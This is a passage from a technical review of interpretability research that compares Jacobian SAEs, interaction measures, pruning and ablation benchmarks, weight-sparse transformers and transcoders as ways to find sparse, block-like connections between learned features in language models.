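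If the curve is a straight line, a Jacobian entry of zero means that the input has no effect on the output over the tested range when the other inputs are held fixed. Straight lines were more common with Jacobian SAEs than with ordinary ones, so the penalty seems to make the relationships more linear as well as sparser. The second derivatives, estimated over steps of 0.005, were effectively zero for the vast majority of curves.

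In another test, Farnik and colleagues subtracted 1 from the input feature's strength, a large change given that the median strength was 2.5. The output feature changed by almost exactly the size of the Jacobian entry for 97.7% of 10 million pairs in layer 15 of Pythia-410m, and for 97.5% of the sample of 10,000 pairs from layer 3 of Pythia-70m.

These percentages weight every pair equally, so they are less reassuring than they look. The median pair in the Pythia-410m layer has a tiny Jacobian entry, so predicting no change would also be nearly right for a typical pair. Suppose the Jacobian correctly predicts changes of 0.001 for 1,000 of the 1,024 active pairs on a token, but predicts zero for the other 24, whose actual changes are 2. It is then right for 97.7% of pairs but misses 98% of the total change. This is an invented worst case, but it shows why one should also report what share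 of the total change the Jacobian predicts.

The actual failures partly resemble this example. In the Pythia-70m sample, 2.1% of pairs formed a cluster in which the Jacobian entry was near zero but the output changed a lot, and another 0.4% were outliers. Farnik and colleagues found that most of these pairs had jump-shaped curves, with the input's original strength close to the threshold. Subtracting 1 from the input moved it across the threshold, and the output fell to zero.

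For example, suppose the weakest selected output feature has a score of 2 and the strongest unselected one has a score of 1.996. If an input feature with a Jacobian entry of 0.005 loses one unit of strength, the selected feature's score falls to 1.995. The other feature then takes its place, and the first feature's strength falls from 2 to 0 instead of to 1.995. A tiny connection can cause this if the two scores are close. On average, 2.1% of the active block is about 21 pairs per token, less than one full row, so a few output features near the threshold could account for most of the cluster.

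TopK links features in a way that the Jacobian does not show. It keeps only the k highest-scoring output features across all blocks, so a change that raises one feature's score can push out a feature in another block, even if every Jacobian entry between the two blocks is zero.

### Features that switch on

The tests include output features that switch off but not ones that switch on, because both features in every pair were active at the start. The Jacobian also misses features that switch on, because an inactive output feature's row is zero even if its score is just below the cutoff for selection.

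Suppose k = 1 and two output features have scores of 2.0 and 1.9. An input feature of strength 1 contributes 0.3 to the first score and nothing to the second. The active block of the Jacobian has a single entry, 0.3, which predicts that removing the input lowers the first output to 1.7. But the second feature then has the higher score, so the first output drops to 0 and the second rises from 0 to 1.9. Li's experiments show that such switches are common in ordinary SAEs.

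One could detect such cases by differentiating the scores before TopK and recording each score's distance from the threshold. In the example, the derivatives are 0.3 and 0 and the gap is 0.1, so the features swap places once the input has lost a third of its strength. This method also needs rows for the inactive output features, or at least for those just below the threshold. The columns for inactive input features are zero too, so the Jacobian does not predict what happens when one adds an absent feature, as researchers do when they steer a model. These features need similar treatment.

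### Removing several features together

Features can interact even if every curve is a straight line. The function y = ab is linear in a for any fixed b and linear in b for any fixed a. Starting from (1, 1), setting either input to zero lowers y by 1. Setting both to zero also lowers y by 1, although the separate effects add to 2. The second derivatives with respect to a alone and b alone are zero everywhere, but the mixed derivative ∂²y/∂a∂b is 1. Tests that vary one feature at a time do not measure it.

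*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) measured interactions between features by removing them in many combinations. From the 16 strongest features at one layer and token, Ma, Mei and Sala chose some and subtracted their contributions from the activation vector. They kept the rest of the vector fixed, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. They then ran the rest of the model and recorded one number, such as the difference between the scores of a correct and an incorrect next word.

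For each prompt, Ma and colleagues sampled 384 of the 65,536 subsets of 16 features, fitted an additive model and a pairwise model to 256 of them, and tested both on the other 128. The additive model has a constant and one term per feature. The pairwise model also has a term for each of the 120 pairs. The first-order SAE Additivity Residual, or SAR₁, is the share of the variance between subsets that the best additive model leaves unexplained.

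They proved that if each feature is kept or removed independently, SAR₁ is exactly the share of the variance that comes from interactions. For two features i and j, the interaction is

Δ_ij = g(both) − g(only i) − g(only j) + g(neither),

averaged over which of the other features are present. If all subsets are equally likely, the pair adds one sixteenth of the square of this average to the unexplained variance. Interactions among three or more features add similar terms.

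The conjunction y = ReLU(a + b − 1.5) helps interpret SAR₁ values. Both inputs start at 1, and removing an input sets it to 0. The table compares the actual output with two additive predictions.

| Inputs kept | Actual y | Prediction from the derivatives at (1, 1) | Best additive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Only a | 0 | −0.5 | 0.125 |
| Only b | 0 | −0.5 | 0.125 |
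| Neither | 0 | −1.5 | −0.125 |

Here Δ is 0.5 and SAR₁ is one third, so the best additive model explains two thirds of the variance even for a pure conjunction. The derivatives at (1, 1) also give an additive prediction, but its mean squared error is almost 15 times the variance. SAR₁ is the lowest error that any additive prediction can achieve, so the Jacobian must fail when SAR₁ is large, but it can also fail when SAR₁ is small.

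Ma and colleagues tested six behaviours, such as subject-verb agreement and recalling facts, in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. Across the 18 combinations of model and behaviour, the median SAR₁ at each model's main layer ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so interactions accounted for at most about 8% of the variance on a typical prompt. The additive model's rank fidelity on held-out subsets, which is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, averaged 0.978. Adding pairs raised the average to 0.996 and improved fidelity in all 18 cases. Replacing the pairs with the same number of randomly chosen triples gave worse rankings, so the improvement did not come merely from having more terms.

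Each feature in this experiment is either fully present or removed. A straight line can always be drawn through two points, so SAR₁ cannot show whether a single feature's effect is curved. The curves that Farnik and colleagues traced can show this, but of the two tests, only SAR₁ detects interactions between features. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution, SAR₁ fell in eight of the nine settings they tried, so smaller changes were usually closer to additive, as expected from the mean-value argument.

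### Are learned features better units than arbitrary ones?

Ma and colleagues tested whether the low values of SAR₁ depend on the features by replacing the 16 contributions with 16 random mixtures of them. The mixtures spanned the same directions and had the same sum, so the experiment changed only how the activation was divided into parts. The SAE's features had a lower median SAR₁ than the mixtures in all 18 settings. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median was 0.022 for the features and 0.120 for the mixtures. The medians were closest for the greater-than task in the same model, at 0.065 and 0.066.

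This is evidence that SAE features are better units than random directions, even without a Jacobian penalty. But it may partly reflect sparsity rather than an absence of interactions. If only one of the 16 features affects the output, SAR₁ is zero however nonlinear the model is, because there are only two possible outputs. Random mixing spreads that feature over all 16 parts, and the same nonlinearity then appears as interactions between them. Comparing how many features affect the output in each setting would help separate the two explanations.

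An SAE can reconstruct activations well and still have features whose effects are not additive. Across six SAEs at one layer of Gemma-3 1B, the rate at which the additive model got the direction of a change wrong had almost no correlation with reconstruction error. Its correlations with SAR₁ were between 0.27 and 0.43.

SAR₁ was also lower at a late layer than at an early one in eight of nine comparisons. For copying a name in Mistral-7B, it fell from 0.177 at layer 8 to 0.020 at layer 24. The random mixtures showed a similar decline, so the drop is probably partly because a change at a late layer passes through fewer nonlinear steps before it reaches the output. A Jacobian across one MLP does not include the interactions that arise in later layers.

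### Adding features and changing the context

Interactions were much stronger when Ma and colleagues steered a model by adding features. They used 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each at a different layer, and measured accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The additive model's rank fidelity was 0.587, and including pairwise interactions raised it to 0.779. SAR₁ was 0.64, so the additive model explained little more than a third of the variance.

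Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap. Steering adds directions that may not have been active, here at up to 16 layers at once. Accuracy also changes only when an answer flips, while a difference between two scores changes smoothly. Pairs lowered rank fidelity in four of the test's 14 subject areas. The results still suggest caution about using effects measured near a model's normal activations to predict effects far from them.

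SAR₁ describes interactions on one prompt at a time, but a feature's effect can differ between prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) examines how the effects of intervening on the same feature vary across many contexts. For most features, no single change in the output scores described the effect across contexts. Features for factual attributes had more consistent effects, but these usually still spanned several directions. A block of features that is nearly separate on one prompt may therefore have different connections on another.

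Features can also interact when they combine to form an activation vector, before the network processes it further. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou et al., 2026) adds products of two or three feature strengths to an SAE's decoder. For example, a "star" feature and a "coffee" feature can jointly produce a direction for Starbucks that neither produces alone. The effect of one feature on the activation vector then depends on which others are active, so the Jacobian would vary between inputs even if the MLP were linear. The learned interaction weights had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often features occurred together, so grouping features by co-occurrence may not put interacting features in the same block.

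### Measuring interactions at each neuron

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) derives a measure of interaction from a bound on the error of an explanation of a network. A crosscoder is similar to an SAE but reconstructs the activations at several layers from one shared set of feature strengths. This avoids having to match different dictionaries across layers.

Let a_l be the actual activations at layer l, â_l the crosscoder's reconstruction of them, and f_l the function that the layer computes. The reconstruction error satisfies

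‖a_l − â_l‖ ≤ K_l ‖a_(l−1) − â_(l−1)‖ + ‖f_l(â_(l−1)) − â_l‖.

K_l is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. By the mean-value bound, this is the largest size its Jacobian has at any input. The first term is the error carried forward from the previous layer, and the second is the new error at this layer.

To bound the new error, the paper approximates the layer by a sum of functions that each depend on only one feature. For each neuron in an MLP, it keeps only the dominant feature, the one that contributes most to the neuron's input on a given token. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input, so ignoring feature j at neuron k changes the MLP's output by at most ‖w_k‖ |B_kj u_j|. Here u_j is the feature's strength, B_kj is how much one unit of it changes the neuron's input, and w_k is the neuron's output direction. The paper divides this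 bound by the typical size of the activations in the layer to measure the interaction between feature j and the dominant feature.

Unlike the Jacobian, this measure includes neurons that are off. In the conjunction at (1, 0.4), the neuron receives −0.1, so both derivatives are zero, but the measure still counts the second input's contribution of 0.4. It can therefore detect a potential interaction before the neuron switches on.

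The measure can also overstate interactions because it comes from an upper bound. A neuron that computes ReLU(a + b + 5) is on for all positive inputs, so the effects of a and b add up, but the measure still counts the smaller of the two contributions as an interaction. This may not matter much in practice. The paper also calculated Shapley-Taylor indices, which divide the joint effect of several features into single and pairwise parts, and removing features according to either measure gave similar results. The work needed to calculate the indices exactly grows exponentially with the number of features, while the work for the new measure grows linearly.

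### Training features that share fewer neurons

The measure can also serve as a training penalty. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports experiments on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. Without the penalty, the dominant feature supplied on average 30% of the total absolute contribution to a neuron's input. The penalty raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. Raising it to 92% increased the error by 25%. Pythia models with 14 million to a billion parameters showed similar trade-offs.

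The experiments removed all but the dominant features at every neuron to test whether those features account for most of the performance. In the second layer, a crosscoder trained with a moderate penalty kept 63% of the performance of its full reconstruction, compared with 10% for an unpenalised one. A stronger penalty made the second-largest feature almost irrelevant, but the full reconstruction then recovered only half as much performance as without the penalty. As with the Jacobian penalty, reducing the connections eventually worsens the description of the activations.

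Having one feature per neuron does not make the Jacobian sparse. If one input feature dominates half of the neurons and another dominates the rest, an output feature that reads from all the neurons depends on both input features. But its score before selection is then a sum of two functions, one for each input feature, so the mixed second derivative is zero. The crosscoder penalty therefore encourages additive effects, while the Jacobian penalty encourages few effects, and a network could satisfy either without the other.

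The results were much weaker in later layers. Fidelity is 1 if the reconstruction preserves the model's performance and 0 if it is no better than removing the MLP's contribution. Even with all features included, fidelity fell from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last. At that depth, finding that one feature dominates each neuron reveals little about what the original network computes. The error bound also accumulates from layer to layer and, by the paper's own account, is too loose to guarantee anything about the performance of a whole model.

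Some networks depend on interactions between features. In a small transformer that adds numbers modulo a fixed number, each neuron combines at least a sine and a cosine component, and the network uses both. Reconstruction error rose sharply when the penalty pushed the dominant feature's share above 60%. The share could go much higher in the TinyStories model without this effect, so how far one can reduce interactions depends on the computation as well as on the choice of features.

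The paper also used the measure to group the crosscoder's 1,536 features into 73 clusters. OpenAI's GPT-4o read descriptions of some features from a cluster and had to pick another member from five candidates. It chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Features that interact strongly therefore tend to have related meanings, such as the features for "liked" and "loved". Treating the clusters as blocks in Simon's sense would also require measuring how much of each feature's total interaction is with features in other clusters.

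## Ablation experiments: can the weak connections be removed?

If the links between blocks are weak enough to ignore, deleting all of them at once should hardly change what a network does. Tests that change one feature at a time can't show this, because thousands of negligible effects may add up. Some ablation experiments delete many links together from a trained network, and others train a model in which the missing links are exactly zero.

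### How SCALAR deletes connections

*SCALAR* scores a pair of SAEs placed at two points in a model. It has four steps:

1. Rank the connections. Integrated gradients estimate how much each input feature contributes to each output feature on 576 samples, and the root mean square over the samples gives the strength of the connection.
2. Keep the n strongest connections. For each output feature, set all input features that are not connected to it to zero, run this part of the model, and record only that output feature. The recorded values together replace the output SAE's features.
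3. Run the rest of the model and measure the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between its predictions and those of the original model. The divergence is zero if the predictions are identical.
4. Repeat this for a range of values of n, plot the divergence against n, and take the area under the curve. A small area is good.

Ablations change the computation itself, so their effects include jumps and interactions between features, which the Jacobian leaves out. But the score, like a count of non-zero entries, does not depend on whether the connections form blocks.

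The divergence does not reach zero even with every connection in place, because the SAEs reconstruct the activations imperfectly. This remaining divergence can strongly affect the area. With 512 features on each side, there are 262,144 possible connections. If the divergence is 4 for the first 1,000 and 0.2 for the rest, the area is about 56,000, of which the first 1,000 connections contribute only 4,000. Improving the reconstruction so that 0.2 becomes 0.19 would lower the area more than halving the divergence over the first 1,000 would.

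The absolute score is the area itself. It favours small dictionaries, which have few possible connections even if all of them matter. The relative score divides the area by the number of possible connections, which favours large dictionaries. For example, adding 512 features that are never active to each side quadruples the number of possible connections and cuts the relative score by 75% without changing the computation.

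### Jacobian and Staircase SAEs

The main tests use a four-layer, 216,000-parameter transformer trained on Shakespeare. They compare ordinary TopK SAEs with Jacobian SAEs and a new design, Staircase SAEs.

Separately trained SAEs may represent the same information with one feature at one layer and three at the next. This creates three connections even though the network only passes the information on. In a Staircase SAE, each layer's dictionary contains all the features of the earlier layers plus a new set. The layers share the features' weights but have separate biases, so a layer can switch off unneeded features. In practice, 55% to 75% of the active features at a layer come from earlier layers. Shared features would also make it easier to check whether blocks persist from layer to layer.

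The table shows the improvement over TopK SAEs in percent. Negative numbers mean that the score got worse.

| SAEs and location | Score | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian, MLP | Either | −602 | 24.5 | 9.6 | −14.1 | 1 |
| Staircase, MLP with residual connection | Absolute | 55 | −2 | −7 | −10 | 3 |
| Staircase, MLP with residual connection | Relative | 78 | 49 | 47 | 45 | 52 |
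| Staircase, whole transformer block | Absolute | 7 | −65 | −107 | −126 | −64 |
| Staircase, whole transformer block | Relative | 53 | 73 | 83 | 89 | 72 |

The totals in the last column differ from the published totals (8.5%, 19%, 60%, −29% and 63%) because the published ones are sums of scores printed in different powers of ten, without conversion to common units. After conversion, the Jacobian SAEs' improvement shrinks from 8.5% to about 1%.

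The −602% at layer 0 hardly affects the total, because the TopK score there is less than 2% of the score at layer 1. The results for Jacobian SAEs are somewhat inflated, because they use the penalty strength λ with the best score at each layer.

An appendix separates the effect of removing connections from the effect of reconstruction error by comparing the pruned model with one that contains the same SAEs and all their connections. By this measure, the Jacobian penalty helps much more. At layer 2, the λ chosen for the table improves the score by 31%, and the largest λ improves it by 91%. But the largest λ also makes the original score 2.6 times as high, so the connections have become easy to delete partly because the features describe the activations badly. At layer 3, every value of λ makes the score worse even by this measure.

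The relative scores for Staircase SAEs mostly reflect the size of their dictionaries. Across an MLP, a Staircase pair has twice as many possible connections as a TopK pair, so its relative score would improve by 50% even if the area stayed the same, and the actual improvement is 52%. Across whole transformer blocks, it has 2 to 20 times as many. The relative score also divides by the total number of possible connections, but the benchmark stops at 262,144, which is all of them for a TopK pair and a twentieth of them for the largest Staircase pair.

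On GPT-2 Small, Staircase SAEs improved the relative score by 38.7% over three layers, less than the 50% that doubling the number of possible connections would give by itself. Their absolute score was 22.6% worse. This test used only three prompts and kept at most a million of the roughly 600 million possible connections between TopK SAEs. In a blinded comparison of individual features, human evaluators preferred the TopK feature 348 times and the Staircase feature 342 times, so sharing features doesn't seem to harm their interpretability. The evidence that sharing features makes connections sparser is weak except at the first layer of the small model.

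### Masks that hold for every input

A ranking like SCALAR's always leaves the question of where to stop deleting. Sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders avoid it by learning which connections exist. A transcoder imitates an MLP, and a cross-layer transcoder can also write to later layers. The direct path between two of its features has a fixed strength, the virtual weight. Training multiplies each virtual weight by 0 or 1:

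s_d = σ(sum over earlier dictionaries u of (M_ud ⊙ V_ud) s_u).

Here s_u contains the strengths of the features in dictionary u, V_ud contains the virtual weights from u to d, M_ud is the mask of zeros and ones, and σ is the activation function. The mask is the same for all inputs, so two features are either always connected or never connected. An SAE for each attention layer covers the part of the model that transcoders leave out.

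The dictionaries run in two modes. In the ordinary mode, each one reads the original model's activations. In the sparse mode, each feature reads only the features connected to it. The training loss has four terms:

- the reconstruction error in the ordinary mode,
- the reconstruction error in the sparse mode,
- a faithfulness term that ties the sparse mode to the ordinary one, and
- a penalty on the number of connections.

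Using the sparse mode alone would probably make training unstable, because errors in early layers corrupt the inputs of later ones. Training could also result in a way of reproducing the activations that has little to do with how the original model computes them. This is a known risk for the whole approach, since *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* finds in a toy model that these transcoders can replace a chain of steps with a sum of single steps.

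In early experiments on Pythia-70m, the reconstruction error fell as the median number of connections per feature rose. But even with no connections masked, the error stayed well above that of standard dictionaries, because errors accumulated from layer to layer. Many features also died, meaning they never activated across about a million tokens. Many features also died in standard dictionaries trained for comparison, so sparse connections were probably not the main cause, though more features died in the sparse mode.

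With about 100 connections per feature, many features and connections made sense, such as a feature for capitalised words after "of". But a feature with 100 inputs is still hard to understand. The sparse mode also takes its attention patterns and normalisation scales from the original model, so it does not explain why one token attends to another.

A more basic difficulty is that dictionaries tend to split broad concepts into narrow ones. A later feature that responds to animals may need separate connections to "elephant", "lizard", "cat" and hundreds of other features, when it would need only one connection to a single "animal" feature. A penalty on the number of connections therefore penalizes summaries that add up many features.

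### Transformers with few non-zero weights

One can also build sparsity into the network itself. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They gradually reduced the number of weights kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. Activations are also restricted, but only mildly, with about one in four non-zero.

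Sparse weights guarantee Jacobian zeros that hold for every input, which a Jacobian penalty does not. If each output of an MLP depends on at most c neurons and each neuron depends on at most c channels of the residual stream, each row of the MLP's Jacobian has at most c² non-zero entries. Normalisation still adds weak links between all channels, because it divides each channel by the size of the whole vector. The channels are also the same at every layer, so they are a common set of units, which separately trained SAEs lack.

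Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that performed well when all the others were fixed at their average activations. These circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in dense models with the same loss on the training distribution. Performance on a task dropped severely when they removed its circuit and kept the rest of the network.

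The circuit for quotes has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It detects the opening quote with one neuron, identifies its type with another, and uses an attention head to copy the type to the end of the string. But its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. In a circuit that counts nested brackets, the six main channels have 283 such connections. These circuits can therefore be separated from the network on one task, but they are not blocks in Simon's sense. The unused connections may well matter on other inputs.

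The bracket circuit predicted failures of the unpruned model. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. The unpruned model made mistakes on such lists, as did similarly capable dense models.

The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are designed to multiply dense matrices. At a given model size, having fewer non-zero weights also makes predictions worse. Widening the model without adding non-zero weights improves both its predictions and its circuits, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

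In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid this drawback by starting from a trained dense model. They approximate a weight matrix W by a product AB of two sparse matrices, so each intermediate unit reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. In models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, they typically needed fewer connections than transcoders for circuits of the same quality, and they used less than 1% as much data to fit the replacement. They could also replace all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, after fine-tuning the non-zero values to limit accumulated error.

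This makes individual units easier to trace, but it doesn't weaken the coupling between inputs and outputs. If AB is close to a dense matrix W, the outputs depend on the inputs just as densely as before.

### Modular weights and separate computations

Removing weights from a trained network can also make the remaining ones more block-like without separating what the network computes. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) studies vision transformers that classify images. Zhang divided each MLP's units into groups and summed the share of each group's connection strength that leads outside the group. The difference between this sum and the sum for a randomly shuffled network measures how modular the weights are. This difference was 0.27 for the dense model, 0.54 after pruning 70% of the weights, and 1.03 after pruning 90%.

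In the dense model, the circuit for an image class contained 15% of all nodes on average. The pruned models' circuits were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger and shared no fewer nodes with each other. If modular weights meant separate computations, the circuits should have become smaller or overlapped less. They did contain far fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights everywhere.

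This result differs from the one for language models with sparse weights, but the experiments also differed. Gao and colleagues trained their models to work with few weights from early on, while Zhang pruned a finished model and fine-tuned it. Zhang also compared circuits that reproduced their own models equally well, and limited how much normalisation could amplify the remaining activations. Without that limit, the pruned models' circuits looked smaller.

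### Circuits that pruning creates

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicated the finding that weight-sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but found that the pruning method can produce circuits that the original model does not use. One test used a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss.

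In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The two names always had opposite genders in the examples used for pruning, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The unpruned model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% when both names had the same gender, so it could not have relied on this shortcut. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that almost always failed on such sentences.

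Pruning can mislead because it chooses which nodes to delete based on how the deletions affect the score. Suppose two nodes outside a circuit contribute +3 and −3 to a score. Deleting both leaves the score unchanged, although deleting either one alone changes it by 3. A large network contains many such combinations. A commenter on Drori's post therefore recommends deleting random subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, or subsets chosen to do as much damage as possible.

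A weakly coupled model would pass that stricter test. The degree of coupling is a sum of absolute values, so if it is small, no subset of links between blocks can have a large direct effect, whatever their signs. A single deletion that leaves performance intact is weaker evidence, especially if an optimiser chose which links to delete. SCALAR is less affected by this problem because it ranks connections by estimated strength before it measures the predictions.

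Drori set deleted activations to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Using zeros generally gave smaller circuits, but Drori suspects that averages would have been more faithful. Normalisation also made the circuits smaller, because deleting nodes shrinks the final activation vector and normalisation then scales up whatever remains. Holding the scale at its original value made the circuits much larger. These results are evidence against the pruning method, but not necessarily against training with sparse weights.

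### Sparse on each input, or sparse overall

Simon and Ando's theorem applies to one fixed matrix, but a feature's strong inputs can change from token to token. Averaging the strength of each connection over many tokens gives a fixed matrix, but it can hide connections that matter.

Suppose an output feature has one strong input on every token, but a different one in each of 1,000 equally common contexts. If each of these connections has a strength of 1 in its own context and 0 elsewhere, its root mean square over all tokens is 0.032. A method like SCALAR's would rank a connection with a constant strength of 0.05 above all 1,000, even though deleting those 1,000 would remove the feature's main input on every token. Ranking connections by their largest effect in any context would address this, but it retains more connections, and a useless one can be kept because of a single unusual token.

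The small language model in *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) has dense weights but is sparse on each input. Only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP are active at a time. Korznikov et al. searched for a circuit separately on each of 15 prompts, and 14 of the circuits needed at most 50 neurons, with a median of 12. Single predictions can therefore have short explanations even when the weights are unrestricted, but a neuron may still have many connections across all prompts.

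Even a fixed weight may matter only occasionally. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) deleted single weights and had a language model write a rule for where each deletion changed the predictions. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied and checked on new text whether this undid the damage. Rules worked reliably for 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. So the fixed connections of a sparse model more often have a role one can state briefly, though most do not.

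*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), from Anthropic, provides the most direct evidence on fixed connections between learned features. It studies a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. Turner and colleagues replaced the model's MLP with a transcoder and wrote out all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and predictions. They estimated how much each weight changes the model's predictions over about 537 million tokens, then deleted weights, starting with those that had the least effect.

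Deleting 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and deleting 85% raised it by 0.07. So most fixed connections can be removed, even all at once. But the remaining 15% still amount to about 50 million connections, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Performance was much worse with only 1% left.

The size of a virtual weight was a poor guide to its importance. For example, the largest weight from the token "IN" to a predicted token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection can only make predictions worse. Deleting the smallest weights first therefore raised the loss much more than deleting the least effective ones first.

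Turner and colleagues also found no clear boundary between effective and ineffective connections. For the virtual weights from "IN" to the predictions, effectiveness varied over about ten orders of magnitude without a gap. In a random sample of all virtual weights, almost half reduced the loss on average, although many only slightly. They estimate that keeping about 2.4% of the connections would preserve 90% of the total benefit and keeping 13.6% would preserve 99%, but these estimates ignore interactions between deletions.

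Without a gap in strength between connections, one cannot find the blocks by choosing a threshold, the way Simon did with chemical bonds. Blocks could still exist, since weak connections inside a block are harmless. Turner and colleagues suspect that the choice of units is the problem, and that the same model might have far fewer connections if one first grouped tokens by language or part of speech.

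## Replacement models: connections between transcoder features

The 331 million virtual weights that Turner and colleagues pruned connect the parts of a replacement model, in which a transcoder replaces the MLP. They are not the language model's own parameters. For a comparison with Simon and Ando, virtual weights have an advantage over the Jacobian through the original MLP because they form one fixed matrix between learned features. But any blocks in that matrix may exist only in the replacement model.

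### Transcoders

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, took up an idea that others had proposed but not explored. They imitate each MLP with a much wider one:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the MLP's input and z contains the strengths of the transcoder's features. Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ z_i.

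A transcoder's formulas are almost the same as an SAE's, but it is trained to predict the MLP's output for input x rather than to reproduce x itself.

Let d_i be the output direction of feature i in one layer and e_j the input direction of feature j in a later layer. Feature i adds z_i d_i to the residual stream, and feature j takes the dot product of the stream with e_j. Leaving normalisation aside, feature i therefore directly contributes

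z_i (d_i · e_j)

to the score of feature j. The dot product is the virtual weight. If it is 0.5, feature i contributes 1.5 on a token where its strength is 3 and nothing on a token where it is inactive. Only z_i depends on the text.

Two SAE features on either side of an MLP have no such fixed weight between them, because the derivative changes with the slopes of the neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one prompt may show that this feature activates another one after the MLP, but not whether Polish surnames always do so or whether English surnames would too. With a transcoder, one can look for a feature's inputs without running the model on any text. Dunefsky and colleagues took one transcoder feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small and computed the dot product of its input direction with every token's embedding. The highest-scoring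 tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are mostly endings of Polish surnames.

The factorisation covers only direct paths. Suppose feature a affects feature c directly with a virtual weight of 0.1, and also through feature b, with weights of 2 from a to b and 0.5 from b to c. Raising a by 0.01 raises c by 0.001 if b is off and by 0.011 if b is on. The total derivative therefore still varies with the input, as in the two-neuron example, but the nonlinearity is now in the features rather than in the direct connections between them.

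Dunefsky and colleagues tested transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. For a given number of active features, replacing an MLP with a transcoder preserved the model's predictions at least as well as using an SAE. In a blind review of 50 features of each kind from Pythia-410M, they judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable.

### Two different kinds of sparsity

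A Jacobian SAE pair has sparse features on both sides of an MLP and a penalty on the connections between them. A transcoder's input and output are dense vectors, and only its hidden layer is sparse. Farnik and colleagues conclude that the two methods are suited to different questions. A transcoder feature is evidence that the MLP computes something related to a concept, while a sparse row of the Jacobian is evidence that an output feature depends on only a few input features. They see no meaningful way to compare the methods numerically without much better automated tests of interpretability.

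The connections are also in different places. The Jacobian of an SAE pair crosses one MLP, whereas a virtual weight connects one MLP to another through the residual stream. The transcoder's training loss does not penalise virtual weights, so nothing encourages them to be sparse. The masked cross-layer transcoders from the ablation experiments are an exception, because their training removes most virtual weights.

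### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

Similar features often recur in several consecutive layers, which leads to long chains of near-duplicates in circuits built from one transcoder per layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore use cross-layer transcoders at Anthropic. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer l is

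ŷ(l) = sum over l′ ≤ l of W_dec(l′→l) a(l′),

where a(l′) contains the strengths of the features that read at layer l′. The virtual weight between two features is the dot product of the later feature's input direction with the sum of everything the earlier feature has written by then.

The largest version for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active per token. With all MLPs replaced at once, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the test prompts. To get closer to the original, Ameisen and colleagues build a separate local replacement model for each prompt. They hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors constant at the original model's values, and add the difference between each MLP's true output and its reconstruction as another constant. The local replacement model then has exactly the same activations and output as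 the original on that prompt.

The only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold at which each feature becomes active, so each feature's score is exactly the sum of its inputs. An attribution graph displays these inputs as edges between active features, tokens, error terms and outputs. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s w(s→t),

where w(s→t) is the virtual weight plus the effect of any paths through the frozen attention heads. One can also compute w(s→t) as a derivative that ignores all routes through MLPs, attention patterns and normalisation factors. An attribution graph is thus a Jacobian with each column multiplied by the strength of its input feature, but the Jacobian belongs to a network from which most of the nonlinearity has gone.

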